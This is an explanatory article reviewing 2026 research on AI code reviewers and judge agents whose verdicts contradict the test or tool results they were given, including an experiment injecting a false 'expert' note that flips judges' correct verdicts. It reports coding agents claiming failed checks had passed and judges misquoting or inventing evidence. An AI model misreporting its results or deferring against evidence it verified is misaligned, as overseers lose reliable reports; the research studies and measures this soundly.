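# When AI code reviewers and testers contradict their own tool results

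## What does it mean for a reviewer to contradict its own tools?

Code review means checking a change to a program before it is added to the shared code. Programmers did this work for decades with help from automated tests, but language models now do a growing share of it. They often work as agents, which can call other programs (a test runner, a file search, a browser) and act on the results. The model's judgment sometimes contradicts those results. For example, a test runner may return output showing that every test passed, and the model may then reject the change because "the tests failed".

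### The review loop

The usual arrangement pairs a coding agent with a reviewer agent. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) describes a coding agent as a language model that uses tools in a loop to edit files, run commands and run tests until it reaches a goal or a stopping condition. Given a description of a bug, it produces a patch, the set of changed lines. The reviewer agent is a language model that judges whether the patch is acceptable. It may run the tests, read their output and open the surrounding files before it returns a verdict of pass, fail or, in some systems, uncertain. If the patch passes, the pipeline merges it into the shared code. If it fails, the coding agent gets it back with the reviewer's reasons and tries again.

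Anthropic has published an account of such a loop for building whole applications. A generator agent built the application one feature at a time. An evaluator agent then used a browser-automation tool to click through the running application, tested the interface and the database, and graded the work on several criteria. If the grade on any criterion fell below the threshold, the round failed and the generator got detailed notes on what had gone wrong. *Adversarial Review* (2026) instead describes a pipeline that runs the tests and commits the change only after the reviewer finds no flaw on its first pass and a critic agent immediately agrees, so the reviewer has no fresh test output to contradict.

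Some reviewers have no tools and answer from the code and the requirement alone. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared judges that only read with judges that could use tools to gather evidence, on web search, data and office-software tasks. Tools raised the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms on a scale from 0 to 1, by an average of 0.13, to 0.72. In a third design, the pipeline runs the checks and gives the reviewer the result as text. The reviewer can contradict the result in this design too, because it still receives it.

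Agent review is already common. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, in which 47% of respondents said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review their own code. The survey reached 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, of whom 325 finished it. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored it. In the same survey, 74% of respondents said a human always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags. When nobody does, a mistaken fail goes straight to the coding agent, which then tries to fix code that wasn't broken.

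### What a test run returns

A test is a small program that runs a piece of the code and compares the result with the expected one. A test runner searches the project for tests, which programmers call collection, then runs them and prints a report. The documentation of pytest, a widely used runner for Python, shows a report ending in "3 failed, 1 passed in 0.12s". The summary can also count other outcomes, including skipped tests, which the runner was instructed not to run, perhaps because they need a different operating system. A line reading "12 passed, 3 skipped" therefore doesn't show whether the three skipped tests would pass.

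The runner also returns an exit code, a number that a program passes to the operating system when it stops. By convention, zero means success. pytest's *Exit codes* lists seven: 0 when all tests passed, 1 when tests ran and some failed, 2 when the user interrupted the run, 3 for an internal error, 4 for a mistake in the command, 5 when the runner collected no tests, and 6 when there were too many warnings. A script that only checks for zero treats the other six codes as failures, even though only code 1 means that tests ran and some failed.

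*SWE-Factory* (2025) builds training tasks for coding agents and uses the exit code to determine pass or fail. In one of its tasks, an import error crashed the test framework during collection, so no tests ran. After the reference patch, all 21 tests ran and passed. The exit codes alone would show the same change if the tests had first run and failed.

*Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where a real fault went unnoticed because no tests ran. A coding agent working on Django, a Python web framework, had to make a query option reject anything other than true or false. Its patch checked whether the value was in the pair (True, False), but Python treats the number 1 as equal to True, so 1 still got through. The agent had written a test that supplies 1 and expects an error. That test would have exposed the fault, but the runner collected zero tests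 and the agent finished anyway.

For a bug fix, it also matters which tests passed. *StatePortal* (2026) gives the standard definitions. A fail-to-pass test fails before the repair and passes after it, so it checks the change the repair was meant to make. A pass-to-pass test passes both before and after, so it catches patches that break something else. Benchmarks such as SWE-bench, which tests agents on real issues from open-source projects, require a correct patch to pass both kinds. An empty patch breaks nothing, so it passes every pass-to-pass test, but it fails the fail-to-pass tests. Passing the pass-to-pass tests is therefore not evidence that the bug has been fixed.

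### From code to verdict

Several steps separate the code from the decision that the pipeline stores:

code → test → tool output → text shown to the model → the model's reading → decision → recorded verdict

An error can enter at each link, beginning with the code. A test result applies only to the version tested, and one more edit can make it worthless. *Looping Is Not Reliability* (2026) therefore ties test evidence to the exact state of the code that produced it. *AgentCue* (2026) similarly lets its reviewers pass a patch only if at least one test succeeds with that exact patch in place. The test may also be wrong. OpenAI warns that tests from pull requests (proposals to merge a change) can be overly strict because developers wrote them to check one specific change. The tool output may describe a crash or a missing program rather than how the code behaves. The model may also get only part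 of the output. For example, pytest shortens long values in its failure messages, and the software around the model may cut more.

The next link is the first at which the model itself can go wrong. Guo and colleagues gave reviewer models a text stating that a correct patch to a PHP code-formatting tool had passed the official tests. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, voted on the patch five times and rejected it every time. Guo and colleagues report that in four of the votes, the model claimed a failure while quoting evidence of a pass. In the fifth, it copied the quoted line but changed "passed" to "failed".

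A model can also interpret its results correctly and still make the wrong decision. In early runs of its application builder, Anthropic saw the evaluator find legitimate problems, then explain them away as minor and approve the work.

Finally, a reviewer's recorded verdict can contradict its own reasoning. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) asked 12 models to review hardware designs and to give their verdict before their reason. In 15 responses, the model's explanation reached the opposite conclusion from its verdict. One model marked a circuit "correct" and then explained that the circuit computed the wrong function. A pipeline that stores only the verdict field would keep the wrong answer. The reviewers in this study had no tools, so their verdicts contradicted their reasoning rather than a tool result.

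### Misreading and legitimate disagreement

Suppose a patch changes how a shop's website computes a product's average rating. The reviewer agent runs the tests and gets exit code 0 and the line "12 passed", but it still fails the patch. Whether it has contradicted its tools depends on the reason it gives.

If a reviewer gives "tests failed" as its reason when the tool output shows otherwise, it has misstated the result. Anyone with the output can see this without knowing anything about ratings or averages.

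If the reviewer's reason is "all 12 tests pass, but the patch is long and edits a test file", it has read the test result correctly but overridden it for reasons that don't affect whether the code computes the average correctly. The edit would matter if it had weakened the test, but the reviewer doesn't claim that. Guo and colleagues instruct reviewers not to reject a patch merely because it is large or edits tests.

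Or the reason might be "all 12 tests pass, but none of them tries a product with no ratings, and there the new code divides by zero". This is legitimate disagreement, because the reviewer accepts the test result and names a fault that the tests do not cover. A person can check for the fault by running the code on an empty list. If the fault does not exist, the reviewer is wrong about the code but has still not contradicted the tool.

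A reviewer is often right to reject a patch that passes its tests. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers of three open-source projects review 296 AI-written patches. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the automated tests, even after METR adjusted for noise in their decisions. (The noise was considerable, as they accepted only 68% of the human-written patches that the projects had merged.) Some of their objections concerned style, while others were that the patch did not solve the problem or that it broke other code. Whether a test passed or failed is clear, but it will sometimes take judgment to tell whether a reviewer overrode the result or considered it insufficient, because whether style is a relevant reason depends on the reviewer's instructions.

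The error in the first two versions of the example has no settled name. "Verdict misreading" is a descriptive label for a verdict that rests on a false statement of the tool result, or that drops a correctly read result without a relevant reason. Guo and colleagues use the term "evidence misreading". On correct patches, it accounted for 10 of 61 verdicts by the smallest of three reviewers and none by the two larger ones. The error can also lead a reviewer to approve a submission it should reject. In one of their cases, the coding agent had changed nothing and the fail-to-pass tests had failed, but the reviewer accepted the submission by a vote of three to two. The accepting votes cited only the line about the pass-to-pass tests.

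A reviewer can misread its tool results and still reach the right verdict. For example, it can falsely claim that the tests failed on a patch that is defective for some other reason, and a scorer who looks only at verdicts will count this as a success. Mahmud audited 1,309 correct "buggy" verdicts and found that 94% named the real defect, while some of the others cited defects that did not exist.

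### Counting the errors

Measuring a reviewer requires a ground truth, the label that a study takes as correct, which usually comes from running an official test suite. Setting verdicts against ground truth gives four outcomes:

| | Work is correct | Work is defective |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict: pass | correct pass | false pass |
| Verdict: fail | false fail | catch |

The rates follow from the columns:

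- false-fail rate = false fails ÷ all correct work
- false-pass rate = false passes ÷ all defective work
- catch rate = catches ÷ all defective work

Suppose a reviewer checks 100 patches, 80 correct and 20 defective, and fails 8 of the correct ones and 18 of the defective ones. Its false-fail rate is 10%, its catch rate 90% and its false-pass rate 10%. Yet 8 of its 26 fail verdicts (31%) are wrong, and this share grows as the coding agent improves and defective patches become rarer. The catch rate alone is weak evidence that a reviewer is accurate, since a reviewer that fails every patch catches every defect.

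Error rates depend on how a study counts abstentions, or verdicts of "uncertain". Guo and colleagues keep them in the denominators, so their catch rate and false-pass rate may not add up to 100%. On one set of 121 patches, their review pipeline had a false-fail rate of 66% with abstentions included and 84% with them excluded. Error rates also depend on the labels. When *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) corrected its labels, partly by removing defective programs from the set marked correct, the measured false-fail rate fell.

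Papers use opposite names for the same mistake, finding fault with correct code. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, treat correct code as the positive class, so a reviewer that rejects it commits a "false negative". METR likewise uses "false negative" for an automated grader that rejects a valid patch. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) covers tools that look for bugs without running the code, and uses "false positive" for a warning about a bug that isn't there. Like that paper, Mahmud treats buggy code as the positive class, but reports "false rejection" and "false acceptance", whose meanings don't depend on which class is positive.

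## How often do verdicts contradict the test results in front of the reviewer?

To count contradictions, researchers need to know which verdicts were wrong, what the test results were, whether the reviewer received them, and what reason the reviewer gave. Guo and colleagues recorded all of this while studying whether a small, cheap model can check the work of a stronger coding agent. In one part of the study, they put the official test results into the reviewer's prompt in plain words. The same results determined whether a patch counted as correct, so every wrong verdict in that part contradicted test results the reviewer had been given.

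### What the reviewers read

A trace contains a coding agent's patch, its commands and their output, and usually a closing summary. Guo and colleagues collected 411 traces from three agents (GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5) working on real issues from open-source projects. They labelled each trace without using a model, by removing any tests the agent had added and running the project's official fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests on the rest of the patch.

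The main set holds 154 GPT-5.4 traces from ten Python projects. Of these, 53 contain a correct patch and 101 are defective. Among the defective ones, 76 leave something out, such as a check or a branch of the logic, 9 break code that used to work, and in 16 the agent changed nothing.

Six models served as reviewers, from Llama 3.1 8B up to Qwen3-235B and GPT-4.1. Each reviewer judged each trace five times, with the randomness of its answers set fairly high. The majority verdict stood, and a tie counted as uncertain. The reviewers read a text but could not run anything, and they returned a decision, a reason and a list of the evidence they relied on. The study is useful here because readers can compare each reviewer's reason with the evidence it quoted.

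When reviewers saw only the issue and the patch, they approved almost everything. Llama, for example, accepted all nine patches with omissions in a development set of 32 Django traces. None of the six reviewers got its best results with the full trace, even though it was longer.

In a third version, a program sorted the changes, matched them to the requirements and flagged possible problems, but checked none of it. Its notes could make a good patch look bad. For one correct patch to PHP-CS-Fixer, the PHP code-formatting tool mentioned earlier, the program flagged that the agent had edited a test file, marked the main requirement as "questionable" and listed the agent's own test commands as failed. The commands had failed, but at least one failed because the test program was not installed.

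The last version added the official results. For a correct patch, the text contained the line "Official FAIL_TO_PASS execution passed for the submitted implementation patch" and a matching line for the pass-to-pass tests. Guo and colleagues tried this version with and without the program's warnings. They used the 32 Django traces to pick the better format for each reviewer, then applied it unchanged to the other 122 traces (90 defective and 32 correct). The chosen format included the warnings for the two Qwen-2.5 models and omitted them for the other four reviewers.

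| Reviewer | Catch rate, unchecked notes | False-fail rate, unchecked notes | Catch rate, official results | False-fail rate, official results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 75% | 98% | 0% |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder 32B | 69% | 66% | 96% | 9% |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 43% | 44% | 91% | 47% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 51% | 41% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 28% | 19% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 62% | 100% | 0% |

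With only the unchecked notes, most reviewers could barely tell good patches from bad. Llama rejected correct patches slightly more often than defective ones. With the official results, five of the six reviewers improved on both measures, and GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1 judged all 122 traces correctly.

The last column gives the closest measure of these contradictions, the share of correct patches that a reviewer rejected even though its prompt showed that the tests had passed. Four reviewers never did this. Qwen-2.5-Coder 32B did it on about 3 of the 32 correct patches, and Qwen-2.5 72B on about 15. These figures are upper limits on how often reviewers misread the test results, since a reviewer may have read them correctly and rejected the patch for another reason. With only 32 patches, a reviewer that made no errors could still have a true error rate of up to about 9%.

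The catch rates are harder to interpret because they also fall when a reviewer abstains. The 10% that Qwen3-235B did not catch may therefore include no contradictions.

Three of the reviewers also judged 59 traces from Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the official results in the text. Each caught all 44 defective submissions. Llama rejected 1 of the 15 correct patches, and GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1 rejected none.

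A pipeline that reviews a new bug fix has no official test suite to run, because the tests that define a correct fix are usually added with the fix. Guo and colleagues therefore treat these numbers as the best a reviewer could do with perfect evidence. The origin of the tests matters less when the question is only whether a model reads a result correctly.

### Ten misreadings in 61 correct patches

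To find out why the remaining errors happened, Guo and colleagues used two further sets of traces, 78 from GPT-5.4 in nine languages other than Python and 120 from Claude Sonnet 5 in Python. The agents had submitted a correct patch in 61 of these traces and nothing in the other 137. Three reviewers, Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1, judged the traces with instructions to treat official results as decisive, and to accept a patch if the relevant tests passed and they could see no concrete obstacle.

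With the unchecked notes, the three reviewers accepted only 12, 5 and 7 of the 61 correct patches. Llama rejected 37 of them, while GPT-4.1 answered "uncertain" on 40. With the official results, Llama accepted 49, and the two larger models accepted all 61.

Llama wrongly rejected 10 patches. In every audited case, it reported that the official tests had failed but cited evidence that they had passed. This verdict misreading affected 16% of the correct patches.

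With only 61 patches in the sample, the 95% confidence interval for Llama's rate runs from about 9% to 28%. For the two larger reviewers, zero cases in 61 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%. At that rate, a reviewer would still get through 61 patches without a misreading about 4% of the time. Even a 2% rate could matter in practice, because a pipeline that reviews 1,000 correct patches a month would send back about 20 of them over test failures that never happened.

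The count also depends on the voting, because each of the 61 verdicts is the majority of five votes and an occasional misreading in a single vote doesn't change it. On the main set, with official results in the text, three reviewers averaged 95.3% correct decisions with one vote and 97.8% with five. A pipeline that asks its reviewer only once will probably make more errors than the table above suggests.

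The audit also looked only at wrong verdicts, so the count leaves out any misreading that happened to end in a correct one.

Another experiment suggests that the 8-billion-parameter Llama model can use this kind of information, even though it contradicted accurate statements about some correct patches. Guo and colleagues took 15 correct patches and deleted one branch of the logic from each, leaving code that still ran. Llama caught 7% of these defects when given the usual notes, and all of them when the notes also named the missing piece.

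### Five votes against one patch

The clearest example comes from PHP-CS-Fixer. One of its rules rewrites variables inside text strings, turning `${name}` into `{$name}`. A user reported that the rule did nothing when the variable was an array element, as in `${name['key']}`. The coding agent found that the rule worked only when the closing brace came directly after the variable's name. The agent patched the rule to search for the matching brace and added two test cases. The patch passed both official test suites.

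This is the patch that Llama rejected five times out of five, despite the two lines reporting those results. Guo and colleagues printed all five votes:

1. The first vote gave failed tests as its reason, then repeated the user's complaint that the rule "does not fix complex variable".
2. The second gave the same reason. As evidence it quoted the line reporting that the fail-to-pass tests had passed, along with one of the program's unchecked notes, which described the fix as unproven.
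3. The third quoted the official line with one word changed, so that "passed" became "failed".
4. The fourth claimed that both suites had failed. Below that, it correctly quoted the two lines reporting that both had passed.
5. The fifth managed the contradiction within a single sentence. It stated that the fail-to-pass tests had passed, called this a decisive signal, and took it as an indication that the relevant tests had failed.

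The quotation in the third vote is false, which a simple comparison with the original text would reveal. In the second, fourth and fifth votes, the model quoted the official result accurately but drew the wrong conclusion from it.

The votes also show why asking again is a weak remedy. Majority voting helps when only a few votes are wrong, but here all five were wrong in the same way. Guo and colleagues blame the user's report, which describes the old failure in detail and which the model seems to have confused with the test result.

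### A larger model that did worse

Choosing a bigger reviewer may not prevent misreading. Qwen-2.5 72B, which is nine times the size of Llama 3.1 8B, was the only reviewer whose false-fail rate did not improve when it received the official results.

Guo and colleagues reran this model on all 154 traces of the main set to check whether the result would repeat. Without the program's warnings, it rejected 41 of the 53 correct patches, the same number as the first time. With the warnings, it rejected 28, compared with 26 before. When they switched to the prompt that describes official results as decisive, the model rejected 40 correct patches without the warnings and 45 with them, so explicit instructions did not solve the problem.

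The smaller Qwen-2.5 32B model failed 44 of the 53 patches under the new prompt, without the warnings. In the earlier test, with a different prompt and with the warnings, it failed only about 3 of 32. Those 32 patches are among the 53, so it must have failed at least 23 of them under the new prompt. Evidently the wording and layout of the prompt can change a reviewer's error rate about as much as switching models can, so it is risky to apply a misreading rate measured in one pipeline to another.

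The researchers then audited 198 false fails from this work. In 173 of them (87%), the model's stated reason contradicted the evidence it had cited. In another 24 the model had cited evidence selectively, and in the last one it asked for a manual review. The five counts from the reruns (41, 28, 40, 45 and 44) add up to 198, so the audit probably covered all of them, including those by the smaller Qwen model. The set has only 53 correct patches, so many of them must appear in the audit several times. The 87% applies only to cases where a model failed a correct patch, not to all the patches reviewed.

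If 87% of the false fails in each run were contradictions, Qwen-2.5 72B contradicted its own evidence on roughly 46% to 74% of correct patches, depending on the prompt and format. Llama's 16% is much lower.

One verdict on a patch to Astropy, a Python library for astronomy, hints at what happened. Qwen-2.5 72B wrote that the official evidence showed failed tests and named the file where they had failed, but the two lines it cited reported that the official tests had passed. The model had also been shown a failure from another run, and it attributed that failure to the official suite. In that other run, the coding agent had tried to test its own work, but its environment blocked the attempt and the notes recorded this as a failure.

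Guo and colleagues advise against making the smallest models reread a clear result. Their Qwen findings suggest that this advice is too narrow, because a model's size does not predict whether it will make this error. They also recommend testing reviewers for the error before deployment, which seems safer.

### Approving work after a failed test

The opposite error, accepting a submission whose tests failed, was much rarer. The 137 empty submissions measure this error directly. As with any empty patch, the fail-to-pass tests had failed and the pass-to-pass tests had passed, so a careless reader could focus on the passing tests.

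With these results in the text, each of the three reviewers correctly rejected at least 135 of the 137. Llama and GPT-OSS-120B each accepted one (0.7%, with a 95% interval that reaches to about 4%), and GPT-4.1 accepted none. Llama's single case is the three-to-two vote described earlier. Llama had accepted 64 of the 137 when it saw only the issue and the empty patch, so the official results made a large difference.

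However, the only defective patches in these two sets are empty, which makes them easy to recognise. The main set includes defective patches that contain code, and GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1 rejected all 90 of its defective submissions when given official results. For the other four reviewers, the published rates do not separate wrong acceptances from abstentions.

### From a tidy sentence to a live tool

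All of these reviewers read a result that someone else had already summarized in one sentence. A reviewer agent that runs its own tests may face hundreds of lines of output with warnings, skipped tests and errors from earlier attempts, which should make misreading more likely. But an agent with tools can also rerun a test when something looks odd. All six models came out in 2024 or 2025, so they are old by the standards of late 2026.

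In one small experiment, Guo and colleagues let GPT-4.1 read files, search and run code while reviewing 60 traces. It reached a decision on only about half of them and ran fewer than one command per trace on average, so it had little new output to misread.

Shi and colleagues studied judges that used tools far more. They sorted the mistakes of one judge model, DeepSeek V3.2, into four kinds: not calling a needed tool, calling the wrong tool, misinterpreting the output, and reasoning badly from correct evidence. Misinterpreted output made up 30% to 83% of the mistakes, depending on the type of task and on whether the model reasoned at length before answering.

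These are shares of the judge's mistakes, and its verdicts were mostly right. The highest figure, 83%, also rests on very few cases, since five mistakes out of six would give that percentage. For two larger groups of tasks, we can estimate a rate per verdict from the published percentages. They fit 41 mistakes in 129 verdicts on file-management tasks, 23 of them misinterpretations, and 33 mistakes in 100 verdicts on database tasks, 16 of them misinterpretations. If those counts are right, the judge misinterpreted tool output in roughly one verdict out of six.

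That is close to Llama's rate, but the two numbers measure different things. Shi and colleagues illustrate their category with a task in which an agent had to fix a bug in VoteNet, a neural network that detects objects in 3D scenes. One layer was set up to receive 256 input channels when it needed 512. The agent left that layer alone and added an unrelated line elsewhere. The judge read the whole file and spent a long time tracing how data moved through other layers, but it never checked the faulty one. It overlooked the error but didn't misstate what the file contained, so this isn't verdict misreading as this reference uses the term.

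Their example of bad reasoning from correct evidence also falls outside the term. An agent had to move all files with duplicate content into a new folder, but it left one copy of each in the original place. The judge compared the files and correctly established this. It considered the strict interpretation, under which every copy had to move, but wrongly accepted the agent's more lenient interpretation as "defensible". Some of the mistakes in these two categories may well be true contradictions, but the published percentages do not separate them.

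### Coding agents that report success after a failed check

After running tests, coding agents must similarly decide whether to call a task done. Their reports cover their own code rather than someone else's, but they still show whether current models' conclusions match the results of tools they ran themselves.

*AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) evaluated coding assistants on 16 everyday Java programming tasks. Each assistant did every task twice, once with a relaxed simulated user and once with an irritable one, for a total of 32 conversations per assistant. GPT-5.4 then read the full record of each conversation and wrote reviews of the assistant's conduct.

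The published report on Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview describes final messages in which the agent claimed that tests or code checks had passed, although the log showed that two checks had failed, one for code formatting and one for build rules. This error is the opposite of Llama's, since the agent reported a recorded failure as a success.

The report links this behaviour to two of the 32 conversations. This count is firmer than the report's broader ones, but it probably misses some cases, since the report cites conversations as examples. Seven reviews flagged unreliable validation or reporting, 13 flagged validation that was overstated or impossible to verify, and 16 flagged inaccurate or poorly supported claims about the state of the work. These larger counts don't measure how often verdicts contradict test results, because they also include agents that ran only some of the requested tests or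 claimed a code change they had not made.

It also depends on GPT-5.4 having read the logs correctly, which is the ability in question. Podivilov and colleagues acknowledge they have not yet published a formal comparison of their model judges with human judges.

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, avoided that problem by searching the logs with fixed text-matching rules. They gave coding agents chains of 20 consecutive requests, drawn from the histories of 140 Python projects, and ran hidden tests after each request. They called it a silent miss when an agent submitted work that failed the hidden tests for that request. They sampled 300 silent misses, 60 from each of five models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

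In at least 43 of the 300 misses (14%, with an interval of 11% to 19%), the agent submitted its work even though its own test output named a test that later failed in the hidden grading, and the last mention of that test showed it failing. The true number may be higher, because agents often print only a summary line without test names. In most of the other misses, the agent's last test run passed because its tests were too weak to expose the mistake.

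These 43 cases don't show that the agents misread anything, because an agent may notice a failing test and decide, rightly or wrongly, that its own change did not cause the failure. The last test run had clearly passed in 78% of the silent misses and in 73% of the submissions that the grader accepted, so ending without a passing run was not a sign of bad work in this sample.

Cuadron and Gupta also had ten current models, including some of the strongest available, act as reviewers. Each model judged pairs of solutions to the same request, one correct and one wrong, and wrote its own tests. The tests ran successfully in 94% to 98% of reviews, but the models accepted the correct solution and rejected the wrong one in only 4% to 19% of pairs. These failures include every kind of mistake, not only verdicts that contradict the test results. A reviewer can follow its test results and still be wrong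 if the tests are too weak.

One of their cases shows how hard it can be to judge an agent's response to a failing test from the outside. Claude Fable 5 had to add a function to a Python library called lkml. When it ran the project's tests, two failed in code that the request didn't mention. The agent found that the same two tests failed on the version it had received, and correctly said that the failures predated its change. The tests were out of date because an earlier request had changed the output they checked. But the agent then edited the code until all the tests passed, which broke behaviour that the earlier requests had asked for, so ignoring the failures would have been better.

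## Why would a reviewer go against evidence it has seen?

Besides test results, a reviewer agent's prompt may include the bug report, the coding agent's failed commands, warnings from other programs and an earlier reviewer's opinion, any of which can support the opposite conclusion. Researchers can test whether one of these causes an error by adding or removing it and rerunning the review. They have done this for some suspected causes, but the evidence for others is mostly a plausible interpretation of what the model wrote.

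### One false note

The most thorough test concerns the influence of earlier opinions. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave four models the full record of an agent's work, along with tools to run code, query databases and inspect files. The models had to investigate and then decide whether the agent had completed its task. The tasks came from five datasets. Three are the database, file and web research parts of AJ-Bench, by Shi and colleagues. The other two are Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has command-line tasks, and SWE-bench Verified, which has real bug fixes.

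Each judge first reviewed each piece of work three times, and the majority verdict counted. Brown and colleagues then added one sentence to the judge's instructions, contradicting that verdict, and ran the three reviews again. If the judge had passed the work, they wrote that a domain expert had reviewed it and confidently found some requirements unmet. If the judge had failed it, they wrote that the expert had found all requirements met. They never named a specific fault.

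The main measure is the harmful flip rate. It uses the datasets' own checking programs as ground truth and covers only the work that the judge had assessed correctly without the note:

harmful flip rate = correct verdicts that became wrong with the note ÷ all verdicts that were correct without it

| Judge | Databases | Files | Web research | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
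| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48% | 40% | 36% | 39% | 37% | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 10% | 27% | 18% | 3% | 17% |
| Qwen3-235B | 77% | 57% | 14% | 33% | 12% | 39% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 48% | 29% | 6% | 14% | 36% | 27% |

The effect size of "up to 40%" in the abstract matches the average for Opus 4.7. Individual combinations of judge and dataset range from 3% to 77%, but the highest figure comes from only 47 verdicts, 36 of which flipped.

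Some verdicts would change on a second review even without a note, so the lowest flip rates may be partly chance. A note from someone who admitted to only skimming the work flipped 11% of correct verdicts on average, compared with 31% for the expert's note. Chance should affect both about equally, so the expert note's stronger wording must account for roughly 20 of the 31 points.

Without a note, Opus 4.7 was the most accurate of the four judges, at 76%. If every note pointed to the wrong answer, its accuracy would fall to 47%, the lowest of the four, while Sonnet 4.6's would fall from 75% to 67%. Sonnet's smaller drop may partly reflect a bias towards its own work, since it produced the work in the Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench sets, where its flip rates were lower than Opus's.

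### Deferring, inventing and stopping early

Brown and colleagues sorted the harmful flips into three failure modes by comparing each judge's record with and without the note.

In cases of over-trust, the judge reaches the correct conclusion and then reverses it. In one task, an agent had to move 200 customer records into a database. The judge counted the 200 new rows, spot-checked several and found that the agent had done everything correctly. It still marked the work as failed, writing "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence."

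In fabricated support, which the paper calls hallucination, the judge invents a fact or a requirement to justify the new verdict. In one case, an agent had sorted nine files into folders by size, and the judge confirmed that every file was in the right place. The judge then speculated that the real check would look in a different directory, and failed the work for that reason.

Under-investigation means the judge stops checking as soon as it finds something that fits the note it was given. In one case, an agent was supposed to analyse a database of about 300,000 employees, but built its own table of 12 and analysed that. Without a note, the judge made 30 tool calls, compared the row counts and scored the work 25 out of 100 for completeness. When it was given a note that the work was complete, it made 11 calls, skipped the comparison and gave a score of 95.

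Over-trust accounted for 67% of Sonnet 4.6's harmful flips and 75% of Opus's. The paper attributes the 75% to Opus 4.6 in the introduction and an appendix, but to Opus 4.7 in the section on failure modes. The flip rates in the table above are for Opus 4.7. Stopping early made up 11% of the two Claude judges' flips, which leaves between 14% and 22% for fabrication. The two open-weight models' errors were spread more evenly across the three failure modes.

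The panel of three language models that assigned these labels was not very reliable. Three people independently labelled 97 of the flips without seeing the panel's answers. By majority, they classed 73% as over-trust, 18% as stopping early and 9% as fabrication. The panel chose fabrication 26 times and the people chose it 9 times, so the fabrication shares are probably too high. The 97 flips were all verdicts on whether the task succeeded, so this also casts doubt on a secondary finding, that fabrication is most common (33%) in such verdicts. The people's labels do support the main finding, that judges usually defer after finding the right answer.

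The two Claude judges tended to be slightly easier to mislead when they investigated longer. The correlation between the number of turns and harmful flips was 0.21 for Opus 4.7 and 0.23 for Sonnet 4.6. For GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B, it was negative (−0.27 and −0.12). All four correlations are weak, and a correlation of 0.23 explains only about 5% of the variation.

The judges also decided how long to investigate, so a long investigation may be a result of the conflict rather than a cause of the flip. In the customer-records task, the judge with the note found everything in order, wrote that it had to reconcile this with the expert's claim, and ran more queries. Brown and colleagues conclude that telling a judge to look harder won't fix the problem. They may be right, but they did not vary the amount of investigation.

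### Which notes do the most damage?

On four of the five datasets, notes of failure broke more correct verdicts than notes of success did:

| Dataset | Correct pass changed to fail | Correct fail changed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Databases | 61% | 34% |
| Files | 50% | 18% |
| Web research | 53% | 14% |
| Terminal-Bench | 28% | 5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 21% | 36% |

The exception, SWE-bench Verified, is the dataset closest to code review. Brown and colleagues suggest that the models may have seen this well-known benchmark in training, or that passing tests in the agent's record make a pass verdict harder to overturn. If the second explanation is right, test results offer some protection. But a note that contained no evidence still turned one in five correct passes into false fails.

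In a further experiment, Sonnet 4.6 received records of failed work and a list of possible error types, and marked the types it found. Brown and colleagues then measured how many of the unmarked types it also marked after reading a note. It marked 65% of them when the note asserted that the errors were present, and 22% when the note only asked it to check for them. It marked 80% when the note was attributed to a domain expert, 54% for an automated checker and 38% for an earlier model judge. The last figure is relevant to pipelines in which a cheap model screens the work first and passes on its opinion.

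This kind of influence can occur without tools. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) found that small changes to a prompt, including cues about authority, skewed the decisions of models that judged code, repairs and tests. *CodeJudgeBench* (2026) tested 26 models as code judges and found that all of them were sensitive to factors such as misleading comments and the order of the answers. Brown and colleagues also found that the influence persists when the judge can check the facts, and often after it has done so.

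Deferring to an expert may not be a mistake, since the judge cannot tell that the note is false and an expert's opinion is normally a kind of evidence. The note also sat in the system prompt, where pipeline operators give instructions that models learn to trust. When the researchers moved it to a message within the agent's record, its effect in the error-type experiment fell from 77% to 43%. Still, an opinion that names no fault gives the judge reason to check again, but little reason to reject 200 rows it has just counted.

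### What the remedies cost

When a judge's first verdict was wrong, a note pointing the other way sometimes led it to the right one. In one case, an agent had claimed a film was on a director's published list of favourites. The website blocked the judge's access, and without a note the judge assumed the claim was true. With a note that the agent had failed, it found an archived copy of the page and saw that the film was missing. About a third of these corrections came from better investigation like this. In the rest, the judge reinterpreted evidence it already had or deferred to a note that happened to be right.

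Brown and colleagues tried four remedies on Sonnet 4.6 and measured their effect on both kinds of flip:

| Remedy | Harmful flips | Helpful flips |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| One-line warning not to defer to earlier verdicts | 5% | 12% |
| Checklist that requires cited evidence for each criterion | 16% | 19% |
| Longer instructions distilled from the judge's past runs | 8% | 13% |
| Second model pass that overturns unsupported fail verdicts | 16% | 29% |

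The one-line warning worked best against harmful flips, but it also prevented more than half of the helpful ones. Whether it helps overall depends on how often the judge is right without a note. If 75 out of 100 verdicts are correct without a note, which is about Sonnet's rate, and the judge then gets a note contradicting each one, the warning would prevent about 10 new errors and lose 4 or 5 corrections, so it would be worth using. It may do less well in practice, because Brown and colleagues wrote it knowing what kind of note the judge would get.

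The checklist barely reduced harmful flips, which fits the finding about over-trust. Telling a judge to cite the right evidence helps little if it has already found it. Similarly, the small reviewer in the study by Guo and colleagues often claimed a failure and then quoted the line that reported a pass.

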